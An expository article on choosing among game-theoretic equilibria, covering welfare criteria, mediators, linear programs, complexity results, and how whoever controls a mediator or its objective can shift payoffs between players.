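# Choosing the welfare-maximising equilibrium in general-sum games, and the fairness risk when one actor controls the choice

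## Games with several equilibria, and what it means to choose one

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game has players, a list of actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers recording how much each player values each combination of actions. In chess one side's gain is the other's loss, but in most situations the players can gain or lose together. Two firms settling on a technical standard, for example, can both profit or both waste their money, and still disagree over whose standard it should be. Game theorists call a game general-sum when the payoffs need not add up to a constant. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classifies every market as general-sum, along with every system whose agents have separate owners.

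To predict what players will do, theorists look for equilibria, which are patterns of play where no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. A general-sum game often has several equilibria, which can differ in the total payoff and in who gets it. Custom, a leader or a piece of software may determine which one the players end up in. A good choice can make everyone better off, but a choice can also make one player better off and another worse off, even though every player is still acting in their own best interest.

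### What counts as an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium the players choose their strategies independently, perhaps with some randomising, and no player can do better by changing only their own:

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′.

Here uᵢ is player i's average payoff, sᵢ is that player's strategy, and s₋ᵢ stands for everybody else's.

Independence is a real restriction. Drivers at a crossroads do much better with a traffic light than by each tossing a private coin. In a correlated equilibrium a mediator does the job of the light. The mediator draws a joint action a from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only their own part, aᵢ. No player gains by disobeying:

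E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every rule φ that swaps recommended actions for others.

Garrido-Merchán works through the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each would like the other to swerve. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both go straight, they get nothing. The best average total in any Nash equilibrium is 28/3, about 9.33. A mediator can raise it to 10.5 by telling both drivers to swerve half the time, and otherwise telling one to go straight and the other to swerve, with each equally likely to be sent straight. A driver told to swerve knows there is a two-in-three chance that the other was told the same. At those odds, swerving and going straight both give an average payoff of 14/3, so the driver has no reason to disobey.

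A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker thing. The player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation, so the only alternative is to commit to one fixed action:

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed action aᵢ′.

Suppose a mediator for rock-paper-scissors always recommends the same move to both players, choosing each move a third of the time. A player who commits in advance to always playing rock breaks even, as they would by following the mediator. But a player who waits to hear "rock" knows that the opponent will also play rock, and can win by playing paper. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. The distinction matters for machines because many simple learning algorithms reduce regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by choosing differently while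 the others' play stayed the same. When regret is measured against the best single action, Garrido-Merchán notes, the algorithms' average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, but in general not necessarily a correlated equilibrium.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, which both use a mediator, are defined by linear inequalities, so a standard method, linear programming, can quickly find the one of each kind with the highest total payoff. Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general.

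### Bach or Stravinsky

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game that illustrates most of the difficulty. Two people want to go to a concert together. Player 1 much prefers Bach (B), player 2 would rather hear Stravinsky (S), and going separately is worth nothing to either. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

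| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose B, because switching alone would reduce player 1's payoff from 4 to 0 and player 2's from 1 to 0. Both choosing S is also a Nash equilibrium. Each equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Stastny and colleagues use the term "bargaining problem" for games like this one, which have several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently.

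In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. This is a reasonable model of two people who cannot talk and have no idea what to expect of each other. A player is willing to randomise only if both actions give the same expected payoff. If player 1 goes to Bach with probability p, player 2 expects p from B and 2(1 − p) from S, which are equal at p = 2/3. If player 2 goes to Bach with probability q, player 1 expects 4q from B and 2(1 − q) from S, which are equal at q = 1/3. Each player therefore goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time, and they miss each other with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Player 1 averages 4/3 and player 2 averages 2/3. Both would do better meeting at either concert, even player 2 at Bach, who gets 1 there. So there is a strong case for letting somebody choose the concert, whoever they are and whichever one they pick.

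Theorists have two well-known tests for choosing an equilibrium from the payoffs alone, and the two can conflict. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is at least as good for every player as all the others, and better for some. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice when players are unsure of each other. With two players and two actions, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a game in which two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each. If one is friendly and the other aggressive, the friendly player gets 0 and the aggressive one 40. Mutual friendliness is payoff-dominant. But against a partner equally likely to do either, friendliness yields 25 on average and aggression 30, so mutual aggression is risk-dominant.

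In Bach or Stravinsky, both tests fail to select an equilibrium. Neither concert is better for both players, and the products of the losses are equal, at 4 × 1 for Bach and 2 × 2 for Stravinsky.

In 1960, Thomas Schelling proposed looking outside the payoffs to explain how players settle on one equilibrium. Anything in the setting or the history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead each of them to expect it, and that expectation is reason enough to play it. An equilibrium that stands out in this way is called a focal point. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a method that depended less on accident, and in 1988 they published a theory meant to select one equilibrium in every game from its payoffs alone. Myerson is sceptical. He suggests that if theorists urged people to play by such a rule, people might take them for would-be leaders, because coordinating expectations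 is one of the basic things political leaders do.

### Scoring the outcomes

Besides predicting which equilibrium players will reach, one can ask which would be best. Answering that requires a welfare function, a formula that combines all the players' payoffs into one score. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, u₁ + u₂. Egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off player, min(u₁, u₂). Nash welfare is the product of the players' gains over a stated fallback. In this game the fallback is zero, so Nash welfare is u₁ × u₂.

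| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play B | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both play S | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin, seen by both, decides | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Each randomises alone | 4/3, 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 8/9 |

Bach maximises utilitarian welfare, with a total payoff of 5 against 4 for Stravinsky. Stravinsky maximises egalitarian welfare, because the worst-off player gets 2 there and only 1 at Bach. A fair coin toss between the two maximises Nash welfare. Stastny and colleagues contrast this with the symmetric version of the game, where the two concerts pay (3, 2) and (2, 3). There a fair coin toss gives both players the same expected payoff without reducing the total, so it is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. In the asymmetric game, impartial welfare functions can disagree, and which choice is fair is more an ethical question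 than a mathematical one.

The coin can also be biased. Suppose a mediator sends both players to Bach with probability w and both to Stravinsky otherwise. A player who ignores the instruction ends up alone, so every value of w gives a correlated equilibrium. Player 1's average payoff is 2 + 2w and player 2's is 2 − w. Raising w from 0 to 1 therefore raises player 1's average by 2 and lowers player 2's by 1.

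### Three powers in one remark

Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022) raise this question for AI systems in the closing discussion of *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, a paper on a neural network that solves games. They write that solving for equilibria could help players cooperate in general-sum games and might leave everyone better off. They also warn that if someone powerful and unscrupulous has influence on the game, the gains in some equilibria could "unfairly come at the expense of other players". This is very weak evidence, since they give the issue only two sentences, with no model of the actor, no experiment, and no account of what would make a gain unfair. The question is a good one, but it doesn't distinguish between three powers that an actor might hold separately.

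One kind of power is the power to choose among the equilibria of a fixed game. Its holder doesn't change anyone's payoffs or force anyone to do anything. In Myerson's example, two people stand near an asset worth, say, 99, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In one equilibrium player 1 claims the asset and player 2 defers, and in another player 2 claims it and player 1 defers. An arbitrator whom both recognise can award the asset just by announcing whose it is, because the loser expects the winner to claim it and would only lose by fighting. Myerson adds that the arbitrator may profit from this power.

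Engineers face the same problem when users share a limited resource, such as electric cars drawing on one supply. In *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026) give an example in which two cars share one unit of charge, and every split that gives each car at least about 0.18 units is an equilibrium. They write that choosing one is "not a neutral act", because the grid operator, market platform or control algorithm that chooses also determines how the users share the cost.

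Theorists often assume that an actor has this power without explaining how the actor got it. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, survey models of a designer who can only give players information, and they state that their standard treatment assumes the designer can pick the equilibrium. A player in the game can also hold this power. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this with a game similar to Bach or Stravinsky, in which whichever player commits first gets their favourite outing and the other follows. In the asymmetric game, the players choose Bach if player 1 moves first and Stravinsky if player 2 does.

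The equilibrium conditions limit how much the choice of equilibrium can harm a player. By going to Bach two times in three, player 2 can secure 2/3 on average whatever player 1 does, so no equilibrium of any of the three kinds can give player 2 less. In at least some games, the harm to total welfare is limited too. *The power of mediators* (2025) studies a class called valid utility games, in which even a malicious mediator cannot push total welfare in equilibrium below half of the best possible, although this limit does not determine how the players divide the total.

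Changing the game is a different and larger power than selecting one of its equilibria. Economists call its benevolent form mechanism design, which means writing the rules so that self-interested players behave as the designer wants. Suppose somebody can fine player 2 three units for going to Stravinsky. Player 2 now prefers Bach whatever player 1 does, so Bach is the only equilibrium left, and the players reach (4, 1) without anyone paying the fine. A mediator who said "Bach" could have achieved the same result, but only if both players expected each other to listen. The rule-writer can also go further, for instance by taxing player 2 on every action until the guarantee of 2/3 is gone. Read literally, the phrase "influence on the game" in Marris and colleagues refers to this power, but their mention of the gains of "some equilibria" fits selection better.

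Someone also has to choose the welfare function. The network that Marris and colleagues built takes the payoffs and the welfare function as separate inputs, so its user can enter the sum of the payoffs or any other function, including one that scores a favoured combination of actions 1 and all others 0. Some methods have a fixed welfare function. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), a training method for groups of learning agents, maximises the sum of the agents' expected returns subject to a cap on each agent's regret, so a developer who uses it is also choosing the utilitarian rule.

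A biased choice can be hard to spot. Someone who cared only about player 1 would pick Bach, as a sincere utilitarian would, while someone who cared only about player 2 would pick Stravinsky and could be mistaken for an egalitarian. The outcome of one game isn't enough to identify the chooser's motive. An observer would need to see the formula used to choose, or the choices made in several different games.

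The selected equilibrium can also depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by three does not change the equilibria, because equilibrium conditions compare a player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. But the payoffs are now (4, 3) at Bach and (2, 6) at Stravinsky. The sum is higher at Stravinsky, 8 to 7, and the worst-off player does better at Bach, 3 to 2, which reverses both earlier results. Nash welfare is still highest under the fair coin. Hall and colleagues find a similar shift in their two-car example. Tripling one car's cost function does not change the set of equilibria, but the equilibrium that engineers conventionally select moves from an even split to about 0.66 and 0.34 in that car's favour. An actor who controls how payoffs are measured or reported can therefore steer the selection without changing the game or the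 selection formula.

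## Proofs that choosing for total welfare can leave every player better off, and where they stop

The mediator's plan for the game of chicken, with its total payoff of 10.5, solves a linear program, which maximises one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. The same program works for any finite game. In some games its solution makes every player better off than any Nash equilibrium would, but small changes to the payoffs, or a different starting point, can leave somebody worse off.

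### The welfare linear program

The unknowns are the probabilities μ(a) with which the mediator recommends each joint action a. The program is:

maximise Σₐ μ(a) × [u₁(a) + … + uₙ(a)]

subject to

Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, summing over a₋ᵢ, for every player i and every pair of actions aᵢ and aᵢ′,

μ(a) ≥ 0 for every a, and Σₐ μ(a) = 1.

The first line is the average total payoff. The second contains the obedience constraints, which restate the definition of a correlated equilibrium in terms of the μ(a). The last line makes the μ(a) a set of probabilities. The problem is linear because the payoffs are known numbers and no unknown multiplies another. For Nash equilibria, the problem is nonlinear and much harder, because players randomise independently and the probability of a joint action is the product of their separate probabilities.

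Chicken has four joint actions, so the program has four unknowns.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 6, 6 | x |
| Driver 1 swerves, driver 2 goes straight | 2, 7 | y |
| Driver 1 goes straight, driver 2 swerves | 7, 2 | z |
| Both go straight | 0, 0 | c |

The total to maximise is 12x + 9y + 9z. When driver 1 hears "swerve", obeying is worth 6x + 2y and going straight is worth 7x, so driver 1 will obey only if x ≤ 2y. The same reasoning for driver 2 gives x ≤ 2z. A driver who hears "go straight" must not prefer to swerve, which requires z ≥ 2c for driver 1 and y ≥ 2c for driver 2.

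Adding the first two constraints gives x ≤ y + z. The four probabilities sum to 1, so y + z = 1 − x − c, and x can be at most (1 − c)/2. The total equals 9 + 3x − 9c, which is largest when crashes never happen (c = 0) and x takes its maximum value of 1/2, giving a total of 10.5. Then y and z must each be at least 1/4 and sum to 1/2, so the unique solution has y = z = 1/4.

| Equilibrium | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Total |
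|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes straight, driver 2 swerves | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Driver 1 swerves, driver 2 goes straight | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Each randomises alone | 4.67 | 4.67 | 9.33 |
| The mediator's best | 5.25 | 5.25 | 10.5 |

If the two drivers would otherwise randomise, each gains 0.58 from the mediator. But if driver 1 has a reputation for never swerving and already gets 7, the mediator's plan leaves driver 1 with 1.75 less. So whether everyone gains depends on what would have happened without the mediator.

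### How much a mediator can add

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, measure the benefit by the "mediation value", which is the highest total in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest total in any Nash equilibrium. In this game of chicken it is 10.5 ÷ 9.33, or 1.125. They prove that it cannot exceed 4/3 with two players and two actions each. Games close to that limit resemble chicken with a bigger prize. Suppose that one pure equilibrium pays (t, 1), the other pays (1, t), a compromise pays t − 1 to each player, and the fourth outcome pays nothing. The best Nash total is t + 1. A mediator who picks each of the three paying outcomes with probability 1/3 gets an average total of 4t/3, so the ratio approaches 4/3 as t grows.

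Giving one of the two players a third action, or adding a third player, is enough to remove any upper limit on the ratio. But a huge ratio may only mean that the best Nash total is close to zero, because the ratio depends on where the payoff scale starts. If both drivers in chicken received an extra 100 whatever they did, their incentives would not change and the mediator would still add 1.17 to the total, but the improvement would shrink from 12.5% to about 0.6%. Ashlagi and colleagues restrict the measure to games without negative payoffs and warn that shifting the payoffs can change such ratios significantly.

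Their results are easier to interpret for congestion games, where each player picks one facility, such as a road or a server, and the payoff depends on how many others pick it. With two players and facilities whose payoffs never rise with crowding, the mediation value is 1, so a mediator cannot improve on the best Nash equilibrium. With three players and two such facilities, the value is again unbounded. If payoffs fall linearly with the number of users, the value is at most about 1.618 for two facilities and any number of players, although the largest value Ashlagi and colleagues found in an example was 9/8.

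All these ratios use the best Nash equilibrium as the benchmark, but players may well be in a worse one. In *Extreme Equilibria*, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) find that whether a given Nash equilibrium can be improved depends mostly on how many players are randomising.

The set of correlated equilibria has flat faces and corners, and it is convex because a mediator can toss a coin between two correlated equilibria to produce a third. Any equilibrium that is not a corner is therefore an average of two others. If those two have different total payoffs, one of them has a higher total than the original equilibrium. The argument therefore depends on which Nash equilibria are corners.

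When each of n players has two actions, there are 2n obedience constraints, and a standard fact about linear programs implies that a corner puts weight on at most 2n + 1 joint actions. If all n players randomise independently, all 2ⁿ joint actions have positive probability. With three players, that is 8 joint actions, more than the maximum of 7, so the equilibrium cannot be a corner. The argument fails for two players, because there are only 4 joint actions and the maximum is 5. Rudov and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of actions and prove that, apart from games with coincidental payoffs, a Nash equilibrium is a corner exactly when at most two players randomise. Whenever three or more do, some correlated equilibrium has strictly higher total welfare.

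A higher total could still come at somebody's expense. Rudov and colleagues need more players to be randomising to guarantee an improvement for everyone, at least 8 + log₂ n in a game with n players. In a game with 1,024 players, that is only 18. If at least that many are randomising, there is a correlated equilibrium that all 1,024 strictly prefer, again setting aside coincidental payoffs. They don't prove that this equilibrium has the highest total, so a planner who maximised the total could miss the improvements that benefit everyone.

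In symmetric games, maximising total welfare can also leave every player better off. Rudov and colleagues study large crowds in which each person either joins or stays out. Staying out gives a payoff of 0, and joining gives a payoff of f(θ), where θ is the share of the crowd that joins. They assume that f is continuous, positive for some shares, and negative when everybody joins. As the crowd grows, each person's payoff in every Nash equilibrium tends to 0.

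Their method gives a simple answer for a protest with f(θ) = 1 − 4|θ − 1/2|. The payoff from joining is 1 if half the crowd turns up, and −1 if almost nobody or everybody does. A mediator calls the protest off a third of the time and otherwise invites a random half of the crowd. Invited people know that half the crowd is coming, so they go and get 1. Uninvited people think it equally likely that the protest is off and that it is going ahead without them. Turning up would give them −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, an average of 0, so they have no reason to go. Each person averages 1/3, and in a large crowd no correlated equilibrium has a higher total. Choosing for total welfare therefore makes every player better off here than in any Nash equilibrium.

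Rudov and colleagues note that in several standard models of competing firms, the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium, so a mediator who can only make recommendations cannot change the outcome.

### When the highest total leaves somebody worse off

Changing one payoff in chicken can make the welfare-maximising choice hurt a player. If driver 1's payoff for going straight while driver 2 swerves rises from 7 to 20, that outcome is still an equilibrium, and its total of 22 is the highest in the game, so the program recommends it every time. If the drivers had randomised independently, driver 1 would have averaged 2.5 and driver 2 would have averaged 4.67. Compared with that, the mediator roughly triples the total but cuts driver 2's payoff by more than half, to 2.

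A planner can rule this out by requiring each player's average payoff to be at least what the status quo gives. This adds one constraint per player, and because average payoffs are linear in μ, the problem is still a linear program. If the status quo is an equilibrium, a solution always exists. In the altered game, the highest total that gives driver 2 at least 4.67 is about 15.1. Driver 1 then averages about 10.4, which is still four times the payoff from randomising, but total welfare is 6.9 lower than it would be without the guarantee.

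Sometimes the guarantee blocks every change. If driver 1 already gets 7 in the original game of chicken, no other outcome gives that driver as much, so the mediator must keep that outcome, with a total of 9 instead of 10.5. The same happens in the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky if the players are used to meeting at Stravinsky, because any move towards Bach would leave player 2 worse off.

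More than one equilibrium may also maximise total welfare. In the symmetric version, where the concerts pay (3, 2) and (2, 3), the total is 5 at either concert or under any coin toss between them, yet one player's average can be anything from 2 to 3. The choice among these equilibria may then depend on a detail of the software. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the set of solutions. Here the corners of the tied set are "always Bach" and "always Stravinsky", so the method would return one of those and never the fair coin toss. Rudov and colleagues point out that a tiny random change to the objective almost always breaks such ties in favour of a corner. For example, adding a thousandth of a point to the score for Bach would send the players there every time.

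Nothing in the obedience constraints refers to the objective either, so the same program can maximise one player's payoff instead of the total.

### The prisoner's dilemma and repetition

Choosing among equilibria can't help when a game has only one. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs from *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026).

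| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Suppose a mediator recommends mutual cooperation with probability x, and with probability y recommends that player 1 cooperate and player 2 defect. When player 1 is told to cooperate, the obedience constraint is x(0.6 − 1) + y(0 − 0.2) ≥ 0, or −0.4x − 0.2y ≥ 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so x and y must both be zero. Player 2's constraint likewise rules out recommending that player 2 cooperate, which leaves only mutual defection. The players then get a total of 0.4, while mutual cooperation would give them 1.2.

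Ashlagi and colleagues call the ratio of those two numbers the enforcement value, because it measures what someone who could dictate behaviour would gain over a mediator who can only recommend it. The ratio is 3 here. A version of *On the Value of Correlation* posted in 2012 uses a family of prisoner's dilemmas to prove that it has no upper limit, even in games this small. In the table above, moving the payoff for mutual defection from 0.2 towards zero makes the ratio arbitrarily large without removing the incentive to defect.

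Repeating the game can add a cooperative equilibrium for the players to select. If they expect to meet again, each can make future cooperation depend on what the other does now. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff today, with δ between 0 and 1, and both players cooperate until one defects, then defect forever. Cooperating yields 0.6 per round. Defecting yields 1 once and 0.2 from then on, which is equivalent to (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.2 per round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2.

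The general result is the folk theorem. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible, which is 0.2 in this prisoner's dilemma. If some pattern of joint play would give every player an average payoff strictly above their minmax value, and the players are patient enough (δ is close enough to 1), then some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game gives them exactly those averages.

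So repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Defecting for ever is still an equilibrium, and so are some lopsided patterns. Suppose both players cooperate in 35% of rounds, and player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the other 65%. Player 1 averages 0.86 and player 2 averages 0.21. Player 2 may go along with this, because refusing leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 0.2. A rule that maximises total welfare would exclude this pattern, since its total is 1.07 against 1.2 for steady cooperation, but the folk theorem gives no reason to expect players to follow that rule.

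### Accepting a small temptation to deviate

Another way out of the one-shot dilemma is to accept slightly less than a full equilibrium. Liu and colleagues came to this idea while looking for agreements that neither individuals nor groups would break. The usual equilibrium conditions only rule out gains for a player who deviates alone, and agreements that fully rule out gains for groups as well often don't exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single player can gain by defecting from any plan that includes cooperation, and both players gain if they switch together from mutual defection to cooperation.

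They also give an example in which maximising total welfare does not settle how to divide it. Three players vote on how to split five coins by ranking themselves. If at least two submit the same ranking, first place gets 3 coins, second gets 2 and third gets nothing, so every majority hands out all five coins. Whatever the agreement, the two players with the lowest averages can both gain by submitting a common ranking that pays them 3 and 2.

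Liu and colleagues therefore look for the plan that minimises the largest average gain per member that any group could get by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator tosses a fair coin to decide which player defects while the other cooperates, and each player averages 0.5. A player who always defected would average 0.6, as would each player if both always cooperated, so no group can gain more than 0.1 per member.

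This leads to what Liu and colleagues call the exploitability-welfare frontier. The exploitability of a plan is the most that any one player could gain, on average, by abandoning it for a fixed action. The frontier gives the highest total welfare available at each level of exploitability. At level zero, this is the welfare of the best coarse correlated equilibrium. They report that raising exploitability from 0 to 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma raises welfare from 0.4 to 1.0. Solving the program for the same payoffs gives the other rows below.

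| Exploitability allowed | Highest total | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Both always defect |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | Half the time both defect; otherwise a coin picks one to defect alone |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | A coin picks one player to defect alone |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | Half the time both cooperate; otherwise a coin picks one to defect alone |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | Both always cooperate |

The first 0.1 of tolerance adds 0.6 to welfare, and the next 0.3 adds only 0.2. Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier always consists of straight segments that never get steeper as tolerance increases. The slope can be zero or any positive number. The frontier is flat in the stag hunt, a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, because the good one already has the highest possible total welfare. In chicken, welfare rises from 10.5 by 1.5 for each unit of exploitability tolerated, reaching 12 at one unit, where both drivers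 always swerve.

Liu and colleagues' description of the 0.1 plan as promoting cooperation is generous. Both players do better on average than under mutual defection, but in any single round one of them gets 1 and the other gets nothing. The player told to cooperate also knows that the other will defect, and could immediately gain 0.2 by defecting too. Players therefore need a reason from outside the game to follow the plan, such as habit, a small penalty or a cost of switching. The general guarantee is also weak. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, allowing an exploitability of ε guarantees at least a fraction ε of the maximum welfare, so a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees only a tenth.

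### The difficulty of finding the best equilibrium

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, even with two players. A fast general method would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

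The linear program takes the whole payoff table as input, and with many players the size of that table is the obstacle. Twenty players with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions, and the program needs a variable for every one, although it has only 40 obedience constraints. By the counting rule that Rudov and colleagues use, some optimal plan recommends at most 41 of these joint actions, but finding them is hard.

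Many large games can be described compactly without a full payoff table, for example a road network with a delay formula for each road. For several classes of such games, researchers can find some correlated equilibrium quickly, but finding the best one is harder. Liu and colleagues prove that computing the highest welfare of any coarse correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in eight classes of compactly described games, including congestion, scheduling, network design and facility location games. A related problem arises in repeated games, where to use the folk theorem, players need to know how hard they can punish one another. Christian Borgs and colleagues proved in 2010 that even approximating a player's minmax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, is NP-hard with three players.

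Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm that works well when the players' interactions are sparse. They draw a graph that links two players if both affect the same person's payoff, and measure its complexity by its treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and n − 1 when all n players are linked to each other. The running time grows exponentially with the treewidth, not with the number of players. They argue that this is essentially the best possible, with a proof that assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns satisfiability problems, which ask whether some setting of true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm keeps a fixed exponential advantage over trying every setting as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows.

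The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both it and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) separately refutes the weaker hypothesis, and therefore the strong one too. The lower bound in Liu and colleagues is therefore no longer proven. It might still be true, but this argument no longer shows that their algorithm is close to the best possible. A 2016 theorem by Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley and Rahul Savani is also no longer proven, because it assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that finding the approximate Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare can take more than polynomial time, even with only two players.

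The NP-hardness results still hold, because they depend only on P and NP being different, and the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time. Liu and colleagues' algorithm also still works. The refutation doesn't help anyone compute equilibria in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

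## Proofs that an outside actor can decide which equilibrium is played

Whoever owns the mediator can maximise any weighted sum of the payoffs instead of total welfare, without changing the obedience constraints. If the players trust the owner to pay them, the owner can also remove any doubt about whether they will follow the recommendations.

### Changing the objective

Suppose the owner of the mediator in chicken has aims other than total welfare. All four plans below satisfy the same obedience constraints.

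| The owner's aim | Plan | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Both swerve half the time; otherwise a coin picks who goes straight | 5.25 | 5.25 | 10.5 |
| Best for driver 1 | Driver 1 always goes straight, driver 2 always swerves | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Best for driver 1, with at least 4.67 for driver 2 | A lottery between the first two plans | 5.56 | 4.67 | 10.23 |
| Lowest total | Both go straight one time in five; otherwise a coin picks who does | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

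Moving from the first plan to the second lowers the total payoff by 1.5, because driver 1 gains 1.75 and driver 2 loses 3.25. Still, neither driver can gain by disobeying the second plan alone. Driver 1 has the highest payoff in the game, and driver 2 would crash and get 0 instead of 2. Driver 2 could have secured 2 without any mediator by swerving every time, so the owner has reduced driver 2's payoff to the lowest that the equilibrium conditions allow.

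The last plan gives the two drivers a lower combined payoff than any Nash equilibrium, yet neither driver gains by disobeying it. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is going straight, so swerving is the better choice. A driver told to go straight faces a one-in-three chance of a crash, and at those odds going straight and swerving both have an expected payoff of 4.67.

The owner's objective can also be biased without changing the recommendation. If the owner maximises w × u₁ + u₂, the even-handed plan remains the best until w passes 13/7, about 1.86, and then play switches directly to (7, 2). An owner who counted driver 1's payoff one and a half times would therefore make the same recommendation as an impartial one.

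### Whether the players could refuse

The obedience constraints already allow for the possibility that driver 2 stops listening. Driver 2 would gain nothing by doing so, because driver 1 will go straight either way and the best response to that is to swerve.

Refusing as a group doesn't help here either, since driver 2 would need driver 1's cooperation and no outcome gives driver 1 more than 7. It can help when there are several losers. In the vote over five coins, a mediator can have all three players submit the same ranking, which gives them payoffs of 3, 2 and 0. No single refusal can overturn this plan, but players 2 and 3 can overturn it together and both gain. They would have to find and trust each other, and player 1 could then try to win one of them back with a better offer.

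A veto before the game starts gives stronger protection. If the mediator needs both drivers' consent, and both would otherwise randomise, driver 2 will reject any plan that gives them less than 4.67. The owner can then get driver 1 at most 5.56, a gain of 0.31 over the even-handed plan instead of 1.75. The veto protects driver 2 this well only if both drivers do randomise after a refusal. If driver 1 keeps going straight after the mediator has left, driver 2 again gets only 2.

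Ignoring the mediator is also an equilibrium, because if everybody ignores it, nobody gains by being the only one to listen. The mediator's owner therefore still has to get each player to expect that the others will obey.

### Promises that never fall due

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outside actor who can bring about an outcome by promising payments. This "interested party" can only commit to paying players amounts that depend on what everyone does. It cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. The players only have to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

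A promise costs nothing if the event it covers never happens. For a target combination of actions z, the lowest bill that the interested party must actually pay is:

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Each term is the most that player i could gain by deviating alone from the target. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.6 for mutual cooperation, each player could gain 0.4 by defecting, so inducing cooperation costs 0.8 a round, which is as much as cooperation adds to the players' total payoff. Every term is zero if the target is a Nash equilibrium, and Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that only equilibria cost nothing to induce. The formula does not include the players' welfare.

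Bach or Stravinsky shows how this works. Suppose the interested party promises each player 2.1 for going to Bach if the other goes to Stravinsky. The game becomes:

| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays B | 4, 1 | 2.1, 0 |
| Player 1 plays S | 0, 2.1 | 2, 2 |

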